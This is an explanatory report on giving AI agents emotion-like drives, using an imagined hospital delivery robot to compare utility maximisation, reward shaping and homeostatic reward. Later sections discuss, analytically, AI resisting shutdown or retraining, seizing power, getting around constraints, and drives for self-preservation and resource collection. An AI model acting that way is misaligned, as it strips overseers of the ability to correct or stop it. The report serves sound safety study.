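# Emotion-like motivation in AI agents: drives that capture attention and bias action alongside reasoning

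## What emotion-like motivation is and how it differs from purely logical action selection

Emotion-like motivation is an approach to building artificial agents (programs or robots that sense their surroundings and act on them) in which built-in drives and calculation together determine what the agent does. Like hunger or fear in an animal, a drive can direct attention to something urgent, bias the choice of action, or mark things the agent encounters as good or bad. Researchers in this field generally use "emotion" to describe what a mechanism does, and leave open whether the machine feels anything.

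This report uses an imaginary hospital delivery robot, with invented numbers, as a recurring example. The robot carries medicines and blood samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards. It plans its routes explicitly, by comparing how long each is likely to take. Its battery loses about 12 percentage points of charge an hour, and its drive motor runs safely at 60 °C but suffers damage above 90 °C. There are also people in its path, some pushing drip stands.

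### The standard design

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" that AI has followed since its beginnings, in which people build systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. The objective can be a plain goal, such as "the parcel is on Ward 6", which an outcome either meets or fails to meet. More often it is a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. These numbers let the agent make trade-offs that a plain goal does not allow, because a late parcel can score lower than a prompt one but much higher than no parcel.

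The agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it needs probabilities as well. Expected utility theory puts the two together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, the theory has three components: a utility for each consequence, a probability for each event, and a norm that ranks actions by their expected utility. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

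EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose the utility of a delivery is 20 minus the minutes it takes. The main corridor takes 4 minutes when it is clear (utility 16) and 12 minutes when visitors crowd it (utility 8), and the robot estimates a 30 per cent chance of a crowd. The service corridor always takes 7 minutes (utility 13).

- Main corridor: 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 8 = 13.6
- Service corridor: 1 × 13 = 13

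The main corridor scores slightly higher. At visiting time, the chance of a crowd rises to 40 per cent, the main corridor's score drops to 12.8, and the robot goes round by the kitchens without anyone having written a rule about visiting hours. Much of the design's appeal is that it handles cases no one listed beforehand, and that an engineer can check the calculation to see why the robot turned left.

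The sums include only minutes, so a motor at 88 °C doesn't change them. A designer can add the motor, the battery and the people to the utility function, and there are arguments for and against doing that instead of building separate drives.

Many agents learn what to do instead of starting with a full table of utilities and probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The *reward function* is the rule, fixed by the designer, that turns events into reward, such as +10 for a delivery, −1 for each minute that passes and −20 for stopping with a flat battery. The *value function*, which is easily confused with it, is an estimate of the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onward.

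When the robot is waiting at a lift three minutes from the ward, its reward at that moment is −1, but the value of its situation is 7, which is the 10 it gets for the delivery minus 1 for each minute. If its battery is so low that it will strand itself half the time, the value falls to 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−20) = −6.5, ignoring the few minutes before it stops. Nothing bad has happened yet, so the reward at that moment is still −1, but the value has already dropped because it includes the rewards expected later.

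The label "purely logical" needs some care. Under expected utility theory, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some utility function describes it as maximising expected utility. One of these axioms is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls results of this kind representation theorems. They concern the pattern of preferences, not the process that produces it, so a robot that ran on drives alone could in principle count as an expected-utility maximiser if its choices were consistent enough. The contrast with emotion-like motivation therefore has to be about process. An agent reasons explicitly when it represents its goals and the consequences of its actions and compares the options. It can do this flawlessly and still act badly if its utility function doesn't account for the motor.

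### What the drives add

Suppose a delivery robot is working out the best order for its next six deliveries while its motor heats up from 60 °C to 85 °C. A signal that captures attention suspends the planning and makes the robot deal with the motor immediately. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) describe a similar process in animals. During fear, attention narrows toward the threat and decisions about it speed up. Goldenberg and Gross regard these shifts as part of the emotion itself, not as its after-effects.

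Emotion-like drives bias action by adding weight to some options. When its battery is low, the robot starts to favour corridors that pass a charging point, without working out what will happen if it takes another way. On Goldenberg and Gross's account, anger likewise pushes a person toward confrontation, fear toward avoidance and guilt toward making amends. The push can be quite coarse. In the controller Borotschnig designed in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (2025), emotion-like states help select a broad policy such as "approach" or "flee", and a separate step turns the policy into a movement that suits the situation.

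*Attaching value to cues.* The standard example comes from experiments on rats, which Picard (1997) recounts in *Affective Computing*. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and his colleagues taught rats that a shock to the feet usually came with a certain tone. The tone had meant nothing to the rats, but it acquired a negative value, and they soon froze when they heard it. They could learn this even after the experimenters had removed the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that scientists had assumed hearing depends on. Similarly, the robot might attach a negative value to the steep ramp outside radiology after several climbs overheat its motor. It would then register that value at the bottom of the ramp, while the motor is still cool.

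This last mechanism overlaps with the value function. A robot with learned values can pick the highest-valued option without thinking through the consequences, so ordinary reinforcement learning already differs somewhat from explicit reasoning. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey of 52 papers, sorts the uses of emotion by whether they change the reward, the state the agent takes itself to be in, the settings that govern learning, or the selection of actions. It has no separate category for interruption. One likely reason is that a simple reinforcement learner picks a new action at every step, so it has no long chain of reasoning to interrupt, while the robot's planner does.

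The functions can also occur separately. A smoke alarm captures attention without indicating which way to run, while a mild preference for the corridor with the charger biases action without interrupting anything. In animals the functions tend to occur together (Goldenberg and Gross speak of a package of changes), but a designer can build one without the others, and each can fail in its own ways.

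### Function, display and feeling

Much of the public discussion of "emotional AI" is about machines that recognise people's emotions or imitate emotion themselves, rather than about emotion-like motivation. Picard, whose book gave the field of affective computing its name, separated these possibilities from the start, proposing that computers might recognise emotions, express them and, in some cases, "have" them (her quotation marks). *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) places current systems in the first category. They can track verbal signs of a person's distress and adjust their tone.

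The hospital robot could have either emotional expression or emotion-like motivation without the other. If a low charge only makes a face on its screen look miserable at 5 per cent, the robot will keep going until its battery runs out. A second robot with no face might return to the charger at 25 per cent every time, and only this robot has an emotion-like mechanism. The survey of reinforcement learning agents lists the first kind under "epiphenomenon", a by-product that has no effect on later processing or behaviour. Recognising emotion can contribute to a drive, as when a patient's signs of distress make the robot keep its distance, but it is then the drive that motivates the robot.

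Borotschnig wants his definition to exclude what he calls mere mimicry, such as a variable that a programmer has arbitrarily named "fear". One rough test that follows is to delete the variable and see whether the agent behaves differently. His own definition is much stricter and requires eight components, including signals from unmet needs, a memory of past situations tagged with their outcomes, and a stage where the two combine to influence the choice. A battery alarm alone would not qualify. The term "emotion-like mechanism" is looser and covers any process that redirects attention, biases action or assigns value in roughly the way emotion does in an animal. The looser term makes it possible to discuss individual components before anyone has built a complete system, but it also covers some very simple devices.

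Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, distinguishes three questions that people often conflate: what a state is like for the system in it, what causal role the state plays, and how the system's states relate to and replace one another. Each question needs its own kind of evidence. If an experimenter alters an internal state and the behaviour changes, that is evidence about the state's causal role, but it does not establish that being in the state feels like anything or that the system has a lasting character.

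Researchers have had to be explicit about this since *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's text-generating AI model. The representations influenced what the model did, and the researchers used the phrase "functional emotions" to avoid claiming that the model feels them. Goldenberg and Gross dispute even that phrase. They look for a reorganisation of the processing itself, such as a narrowing of attention or a shift in motivation that lasts through an episode, though they don't require feeling, facial expressions or a racing heart. In their view, a representation that makes some words likelier falls short of that standard. If a hot motor makes the hospital robot stop planning and keep its sensors and choices on the motor until it cools,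 the robot would seem to come closer to their standard than a chatbot with an anxious tone, even though its parts are far simpler.

Some theorists won't accept a functional definition because, as Borotschnig acknowledges, they reserve the word "emotion" for states that essentially involve a self or an experience. He replies that his target is narrower and that he keeps the familiar labels only for convenience. That seems right for engineering purposes, since whether the robot feels pain from its hot motor doesn't affect whether it stops on the ramp.

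### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is a psychology paper, Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). Ulric Neisser had complained in 1963 that computer programs, unlike people, think without emotion and pursue one motive at a time. Simon set out to show that a theory of thinking as information processing could account for both emotion and multiple motives. He treated the mind as a serial processor, which can do only a few things at once, with many needs to serve. It must be able to stop working on a goal, or the first goal would occupy it forever. It can stop when it reaches the goal, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when every attempt has failed. Other needs wait in a queue, and Simon thought this would be enough in a mild environment, without emotion. But some needs are urgent, so the processor must also be interruptible,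 and Simon identified emotion with this interrupt mechanism. He was explicitly writing about humans and largely set aside their feelings. Picard cited him thirty years later in her case for emotion in computers, and Borotschnig still builds on his work.

Waser's (2010) *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* applied the idea to machines for a different purpose. It proposed a hierarchy with one abstract, unchanging goal at the top and, at the bottom, reflexive "'sensations, emotions, and attentional effects' and other enforcing biases". These biases are meant to keep behaviour roughly correct even when the machine is uncertain, immature, faulty or sabotaged, so the low-level emotions are a safeguard for when reasoning fails. Suppose a software fault makes the hospital robot's planner treat a crowded corridor as empty. A built-in aversion to moving fast near people would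 still slow the robot down, as long as the aversion took its input directly from the sensors and did not depend on the planner's map. This contrasts with the common worry that emotions would make machines dangerous. Picard had imagined readers asking who would want a computer that could feel angry at them, and had mentioned HAL, the computer in the film *2001* that kills its crewmates, ostensibly out of fear.

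## Deciding whether a reasoning agent needs drives at all

The hospital robot's designer could leave out drives, put everything she cares about into the utility function, and let the robot calculate what to do. Philosophers, neurologists and computer scientists have offered several reasons to think this would not be enough. Some are much stronger than others, and the most famous, which comes from patients with brain damage, is weaker than its reputation suggests.

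### The cost of thinking

Suppose the robot has six deliveries to make and two possible routes for each. There are 720 orders in which to make the deliveries and 64 combinations of routes, which gives 46,080 plans. A planner that scores 10,000 plans a second can score them all in under five seconds. With ten deliveries there are about 3.7 billion plans, and the same planner needs more than four days. Clever algorithms are far faster, but a real hospital also has lifts, visitors and spills, and the planner can't consider everything that might matter. The robot therefore needs a way to select, with little computation, which options to evaluate in detail. In people, emotion seems to help with this selection; someone running from a dog, for example, does not compare routes. Simon's case for interruption concerned urgent needs, and this argument extends it to every option the agent might waste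 time on.

A decision theorist can reply that thinking is itself an action, with costs and benefits like any other. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this reply in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Roughly, a computation is worth doing when its value is positive:

value of a computation = expected gain from a better choice − cost of the delay

Suppose the robot has a usable plan and could spend two more seconds looking for a better one. If there is a 10 per cent chance of saving a minute, the expected gain is 6 seconds, so the search is worthwhile. Once the easy improvements are gone, the chance drops to 1 per cent and the expected gain to 0.6 seconds, so the robot should start moving. The same calculation covers the hot motor. If two more seconds of planning bring a 1 per cent chance of burning out the motor, and the designer counts a burnt-out motor as an hour of lost time, the delay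 adds an expected loss of 36 seconds. The robot should drop the plan and see to the motor, and it can work this out without anything resembling fear.

This calculation also takes time, and so would a further calculation to decide whether to do it. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress with simplifying assumptions, such as valuing each step of thought as if the agent would act immediately after it. So even their agent relies on some rule that it applies without first evaluating it, though the designer can choose that rule carefully in advance. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Devika Subramanian focused on finding the program that does best on a machine of a given speed, rather than the best action at each moment.

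The most effective agent might work nothing like an animal. Chess programs, for example, skip branches of play that a mathematical test shows can't affect the choice of move, and they do this without anything modeled on boredom. Limited computing power is therefore a good reason to build in controls on thinking that are quick to run, but not a reason to model them on fear or hunger. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "emotion-like", which in the loose sense already covers a switch that suspends the planner at 85 °C. Designers who want to copy animals more closely would need evidence that the animal mechanism does something a simpler rule would not.

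### The Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought he had such evidence. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They did well on tests of intellect but made terrible decisions about their own lives. His explanation, published in *Descartes' Error* (1994), is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models* (Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin, 2025) describes how it is meant to work. At first, a person reacts emotionally to the outcome of a choice. After enough repetitions, the reaction becomes attached to the option itself, and the person's body produces some of it, such as a little sweat, before the next such choice. This bodily state then pushes the person toward or away from the option, whether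 or not they notice. On Damasio's account, his patients could still reason about consequences but no longer got this push.

His group at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. The player picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins some play money, and some cards also carry a loss.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses over ten cards | Net over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
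| A | $100 | $1,250, spread over several cards | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 on a single card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, spread over several cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 on a single card | +$250 |

The players know none of this, and don't know when the game will end. Deck B is especially misleading because its first nine cards are all wins. A player who kept a running average would value it at +$100 a card after nine cards and −$25 after ten. Electrodes on the players' hands measure skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, and the experimenters examine the readings from the few seconds before each choice.

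Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues reported the best-known result in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Healthy players began to choose well before they could explain which strategy was best. They also began to sweat ahead of risky choices before they explicitly knew the choices were risky. The patients never developed this anticipatory response. Some eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Bechara's group concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them.

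If that is right, people who had explicit knowledge of their options still kept losing money. That ought to worry anyone building a robot that only plans, because such knowledge is all the robot has.

The claim about healthy players depends heavily on how the experimenters asked players what they knew. Bechara's group stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players for everything they knew about what was going on and how they felt about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players weren't mentioning things they knew but weren't yet sure of. They ran the game with 40 undergraduates. Half answered the original questions, and their results reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997. The other half answered a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck,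 estimate how much it paid and how often and how much it lost, and name the deck they would pick if they had to stick with one.

The detailed questions showed that players' knowledge did not lag behind their play. From the first round of questions onward, most players could identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Their answers were more reliable than their play, perhaps because some were still exploring or enjoyed a risk. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice.

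Maia and McClelland argued that unconscious bias is not needed to explain good play in this game. They acknowledged that conscious knowledge might not have caused the players' choices, since players might consult the same memories separately for their answers and for their choices. They also noted that the game favours explicit reasoning, because players can take their time and see every outcome as a number. A robot dodging a drip stand has neither advantage, so we could infer little about fast physical decisions even if somatic markers played no part in the card game.

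The sweating is ambiguous too. The two bad decks also have the most variable payouts, so players might sweat because they are uncertain. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks varied most. Players then sweated more before choosing a good deck, and still chose the good decks more often. Damasio's group answered that the bodily state might have been positive in that version. If so, sweating alone can't steer a player, who would need some further signal to know whether to choose the deck or avoid it.

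Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected that the 2004 experiment had included no patients and had not measured skin conductance. The objection was fair, because a bodily signal might have come even earlier than the knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, therefore measured both knowledge and skin conductance in the same 32 people. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and before that point their anticipatory sweating did not differ between good and bad decks. They also point out that the difference in anticipatory sweating reported in 1997 was not statistically significant. Their sample was small enough to miss a weak effect, so this evidence counts against the hypothesis but doesn't settle the matter.

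Maia and McClelland favour the explanation that the patients have trouble reversing what they have learned. Decks A and B look best early on, so a good player has to learn to prefer them and then learn to avoid them. Several experiments had found that people with this kind of brain damage are bad at such reversals. In one, touching a certain pattern on a screen earned a point until the experimenters switched the rule, and the patients could report that the rule had changed but kept responding in the old way. Fellows and Farah then reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, and the patients did about as well overall as healthy people. That is hard to explain if they had lost the signals people normally use to tell good options from bad.

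The dispute continues. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found a small to moderate relationship between anticipatory sweating and good play. They explain that such findings are hard to interpret because many studies average each player's 100 responses and then compare players. The relationship could arise simply because attentive players sweat more and also play better. Damasio claimed that a reaction before a particular card changes the choice of that card, and testing this requires a statistical model that separates changes within a person from differences between people. According to Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues, even supporters of the hypothesis regard the evidence that bodily states influence decisions as its weakest part.

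The body's reaction is the part of Damasio's account that matters least for a machine. In that account, the brain evaluates what is at stake, the body reacts, and the brain senses the reaction and uses it to decide. A robot can store "this ramp is bad" as a number and read it directly. Keeping such numbers up to date when the world changes seems harder, and it may also be what Damasio's patients could not do.

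### Sloman's objection, and his disagreement with Minsky

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on the design of minds, thought the inference from brain damage would fail even if all the experiments had held up. An injury that impairs both emotion and decision-making does not show that decisions depend on emotion, because both might depend on something else that the injury destroyed. Cutting the hospital robot's main power cable would stop both its beeper and its wheels, even though the beeper does not drive the wheels. Sloman suggested that the frontal lobes help to control attention and manage competing motives. In his view, intelligent behaviour needs that control, and the more complicated human emotions arise from the same machinery.

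It is difficult to learn what an emotion-like signal contributes by studying patients, because injuries do not remove one signal and leave everything around it intact. An engineer can remove a single signal from a robot, so machines are better suited than patients to testing this.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took nearly the opposite view. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions. He thought a machine committed to a single cause would be as stupid as one that cared about nothing. He imagined engineers building an artificial animal by listing its needs and giving each its own specialist, such as one for thirst and another for warmth. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he described emotional states as different ways of thinking, each of which turns some mental resources on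 and others off. An angry person, for example, acts faster and plans less. A designer could build both the specialists and a mechanism for switching resources on and off.

*Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981), which Sloman had written with Monica Croucher, sounds like agreement but rests on different reasoning. A robot with many motives and limited resources in a changing world must be able to form new motives, compare them, and let one disturb the pursuit of another. Any robot that can do this will sometimes get into states in which a concern keeps interrupting whatever else it is doing. Sloman and Croucher thought that emotions consist of processes like these. On this view, designers don't have to build in anxiety. Sloman compared it to "thrashing", which happens without anyone programming it when an overloaded computer spends so much time moving data in and out of memory that it gets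 little else done.

Suppose the robot's battery is at 26 per cent, its motor is at 84 °C and there is a crowd outside radiology. The battery monitor, the motor monitor and then the collision sensor interrupt the planner, and the robot never finishes planning its route. A nurse might call the robot flustered, but its designer didn't build in that behaviour, and it doesn't help the robot.

How much Minsky and Sloman differ depends on what counts as the emotion. Both would give the robot interrupts, and Sloman included fast alarm systems in his designs. If the interrupt itself is the emotion-like mechanism, it is a part the designer should build, and Minsky's approach fits. But Sloman seems right about the flustered afternoon, which the designer should try to predict and limit. To test whether the robot needs a state, the designer can remove it, keep the motives and monitors, and see whether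 the robot gets worse at anything. Removing a general switch into fast, narrow processing may well make it worse.

*The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (Montemayor, 2023) argues that intelligence by its nature requires drives, because genuinely intelligent agents act to satisfy their own needs, and a system without this link between motivation and need only simulates intelligence. Montemayor accepts that such a system could be at least as reliable as a person. His claim therefore affects whether to call the robot intelligent, and perhaps how much credit or blame it deserves, but not how reliably it can deliver blood samples to the laboratory.

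### Writing the drive into the utility function

Suppose the designer has decided that the robot should shy away from the ramp when its motor is warm. She may still doubt that it needs a drive for this. If the aversion is worth 3 points against the ramp, she can subtract 3 from the ramp's utility and get the same choice. For a single decision this always works. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility plus a bias b is choosing exactly as if it had the utilities

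U′(a) = EU(a) + b(a)

for each action a. A similar trick covers whole courses of behaviour. Take any agent that always does the same thing in the same state, and define a reward of 1 whenever it does what it would have done anyway and 0 whenever it doesn't. The agent is now a perfect maximiser of reward. If its bias grows as the battery runs down, the designer just includes the battery level in the description of the state. The trick is valid, but it gives her very little help, because she has to know what the agent would do in every state before she can write the reward function.

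Designers often give a learning agent extra rewards along the way, as a trainer gives a dog treats for partial success. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) proved under what conditions this "shaping" leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Shaping can easily go wrong, as in a case they recount where an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving toward its goal but received no penalty for moving away, and so learned to ride in circles near the start.

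The solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay the agent for the change in potential as it moves from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that fixes how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Set γ to 1 for simplicity, and give the robot a potential of 0 when its motor is at 60 °C and −2 when it is at 80 °C. A climb that heats the motor to 80 °C now costs 2 points, and the robot gets them back when the motor cools. Over a whole trip the terms in the middle cancel:

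[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_last)] = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential at the end of every trip to 0, every route from the same starting state earns the same extra amount, −Φ(s₀). The ranking of the routes therefore stays the same, and riding in circles earns no extra reward. The same cancellation works when γ is less than 1. Ng and his colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best behaviour in at least one environment.

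This result separates two kinds of drives that people raising the redundancy objection tend to treat as one. A potential-based fear is strictly redundant, because a perfect reasoner would do the same without it. For the same reason, it can't protect the motor if the original reward function ignores motor damage. A robot that finishes its delivery at 95 °C gets back all the points the fear subtracted, so it has no reason to do anything differently next time. To protect the motor, the fear has to subtract points the robot never recovers, say 2 for every minute above 80 °C. The designer can write that penalty into the reward function as well, but it changes what the robot is trying to achieve, so the fear is no longer redundant.

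Even when two designs are formally equivalent, the robots can differ in how much they compute and how fast they learn, which can matter on a ward. A planner that takes the motor into account has to predict its temperature along every route, while a drive needs only one sensor reading and a comparison. Ng and his colleagues found that a good potential made agents learn a simple navigation task much faster, although the best route was the same with or without it. Eric Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (2003) explains part of this by showing that, for a common type of learner, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of value. An inborn fear of heat would then work like an initial estimate that heat is bad, so the robot wouldn't have to burn out several motors to learn this.

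Equivalence also holds only for the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose two hospital robots have made identical choices for a year. One uses a model to predict motor temperatures and avoids plans that exceed 80 °C, while the other has a drive that stops it whenever its sensor reads 80 °C. The hospital then buys heavier carts. The first robot's model still predicts 78 °C on the ramp, so it climbs, and its motor reaches 92 °C. The robot with the drive stops halfway up. But if the hospital later fits motors that are safe to 120 °C, an engineer can correct one number in the model, while the robot with the drive will keep stopping on the ramp unnecessarily until someone remembers to reset it.

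The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes another way the translation into utilities can mislead. An agent with a strict rule against lying will refuse to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. Anyone who models it as trying to minimise its total number of lies will predict the wrong action. A utility function can still fit the agent, but it has to change over time so that at each moment it penalises only lies told at that moment.

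Some theorists, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect powerful agents to lose such quirks, because inconsistent preferences are exploitable. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. Carlsmith replies that refusing to lie doesn't involve circular preferences at any one time, and that even if it did, the size of the losses would matter. People who want to succeed usually gain more from working on their energy or public speaking than from making themselves impossible to exploit in this way. The same reply would apply to a delivery robot with a slightly irrational dislike of ramps. Carlsmith does accept the more ordinary worry that any constraint on an agent working hard toward some outcome will get in its way, and that a capable agent may look for ways around it.

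### Whether the drives should be human-like

A designer who does want drives might copy human ones because people understand them. A nurse, for example, has a lifetime's practice predicting what frightened, hungry and irritated people will do. If a robot's motives worked like theirs, she could use that experience to predict its behavior, whether or not it felt anything.

Carlsmith argues that safety does not require this. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contend that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives that produce good behaviour in training and disaster once the systems are powerful. By "human-like" Carlsmith means built on human concepts, not having human emotions, so a machine that wanted only to make paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would count. His argument still bears on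 drives because it concerns how closely a machine's motives have to match ours.

Carlsmith thinks that depends on what the motives are for. If an AI is going to reshape the whole future according to its goals, small errors in those goals could ruin everything, because the AI will push the errors to extremes. He would rather build AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The motive then works as a filter on actions, and it only has to correctly sort the options the AI actually meets. He compares this to recognising a photograph of a cat, as opposed to producing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers recognise cats in a rather inhuman way and can be fooled by carefully altered pictures that would not fool a person, but they are reliable enough for many uses.

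His main example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If a commitment to honesty would have kept the AI from going rogue, a commitment to schmonesty may too, provided the two concepts still agree in the cases where going rogue is possible. People's concepts of honesty also differ in unusual cases, and we don't conclude from this that other people are dishonest.

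The weak point is the condition introduced by "provided". Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations, which is where the danger lies. Part of his optimism comes from how well the AI systems of the time behaved in unfamiliar conditions, and that sort of evidence goes out of date quickly. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain machines smarter than people, and wants researchers to find a way to avoid doing so. His argument therefore shows only that a motive can differ from its human counterpart and still be safe. He would agree that a designer who can choose should prefer a motive she understands.

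Copying people is a doubtful way to achieve this, however. As Carlsmith observes, humans generally resist being killed or brainwashed, the nearest human equivalents of shutdown and retraining. A robot with a faithful copy of human fear might well resist being switched off. Familiarity can also give false confidence. A nurse who thinks of the robot as frightened of the ramp may expect encouragement to calm it, when it will only help if the motor cools below 80 °C. Decades of experiments with four decks of cards have not settled why the players choose as they do, which suggests that people understand one another less well than this argument assumes. For the robot on the ward, a simple aversion with a known threshold would probably be easier to predict than a good imitation of human fear.

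## Choosing the drives and giving each a point of satisfaction

A designer who wants to give her robot drives has to decide which needs it will have and, for each need, whether more is always better or whether there is a level at which the robot has enough. The second decision matters a great deal for safety, because an agent that never has enough of something always has a reason to get more of it.

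### Two lists of needs

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner drew up an influential list of needs as part of his Psi theory, an account of how human thinking, motivation and emotion fit together. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, has been implementing the theory in software called MicroPsi since 2003. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) sorts the needs into three groups. The physiological needs are food, water and integrity (an undamaged body). The social needs are affiliation and legitimacy, which covers both acceptance by a group and living up to one's own standards. The cognitive needs are competence, the reduction of uncertainty, and aesthetics.

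Each need has a target level and a current level, and the gap between them produces an urge. An urge becomes a motive when the agent connects it with a situation that would close the gap. If the hospital robot's charge stands at 4 and its target is 10, it has an urge, which becomes a motive once the robot has learned that parking at the charging point helps. In Bach's design every goal serves at least one built-in need, but the agent finds the goals for itself. The needs give an agent without an assigned task a reason to do one thing rather than another. The cognitive needs are important because an agent with only bodily needs could stop once it was fed and unhurt, whereas a need to reduce uncertainty would keep it exploring. Bach also uses these needs to model human personality, by changing how fast each one builds up and how much the agent gains from satisfying it. His extravert, for example,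 runs short of affiliation quickly and gains a lot from getting it.

The other list, from Morgan Waser's *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System* (2014), has five drives: self-preservation, rationality, self-improvement, resource collection and community. (Mark Waser, whom the paper cites, proposed low-level emotions as a safeguard in 2010.) The drives come partly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that some subgoals, such as staying intact and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Morgan Waser traces human feelings back to the drives, so that greed comes from resource collection and loneliness from community. The list is meant to support safety, because Morgan Waser argues that a machine governed by rationality alone might decide to take over, and that a drive for community would give it a reason not to.

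| | Psi theory and MicroPsi | Morgan Waser |
|---|---|---|
| Body | food, water, integrity | self-preservation, resource collection |
| Other people | affiliation, legitimacy | community |
| Mind | competence, uncertainty reduction, aesthetics | rationality, self-improvement |

The lists cover similar ground, but a designer can't use them in the same way. An agent can have enough water. Resource collection and self-improvement are more open-ended, and Morgan Waser's paper doesn't give a point at which either should stop. Omohundro also expected agents to develop such tendencies without anyone building them in. The five drives are therefore more useful as a list of things to watch for, since a designer who built them in would be deliberately adding some of the behaviour that worried Omohundro.

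MicroPsi's list is closer to something a designer could build from, though a delivery robot has little need for a drive for aesthetics. Bach adds that physiological drives take over when the body's automatic regulation fails. The robot's cooling fan can handle an ordinary warm corridor, so a drive is useful only where the fan can't cope, such as on the ramp outside radiology. The designer chooses two needs, charge and cooling margin, that the robot can measure and affect through its actions. For charge, 10 means 80 per cent full and each unit is 8 percentage points, because lithium batteries wear out faster if they stay completely full. For cooling margin, 10 means the motor is at 60 °C, each unit is 3 °C, and 0 is the point where damage begins. She caps this reading at 10 because a cold motor does no harm.

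### Reward as a return to the set point

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned such needs into a reward in a model of animal learning. Physiologists had long described homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps variables like temperature and glucose near a set point, but their models didn't explain how an animal learns a complicated way of getting food. Reinforcement learning explained the learning but assumed the reward was already defined. Keramati and Gutkin connected the two by defining reward as movement toward the set points.

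They describe the animal's internal state H as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, with a set point h* for each. The drive D is the distance between the state and the set points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters that determine how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

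r = D(H) − D(H + K)

When n and m are both 2, D is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. The paper uses that name for n = m = 1, but that setting adds up the deviations. Suppose the robot's charge is 4 and its cooling margin is 8, and the motor's temperature stays the same while the battery charges.

- At the start, D = √(6² + 2²) = 6.32.
- Four units of charge bring D down to √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, so the reward is 3.50.
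- Four more units take the charge to 12, where D is again √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, so the reward is 0.

The second charge earns no net reward because the robot overshoots its point of satisfaction. The first two units lower D to 2, for a reward of 0.83, and the next two cancel this gain. A robot that can unplug itself does best by stopping at 10.

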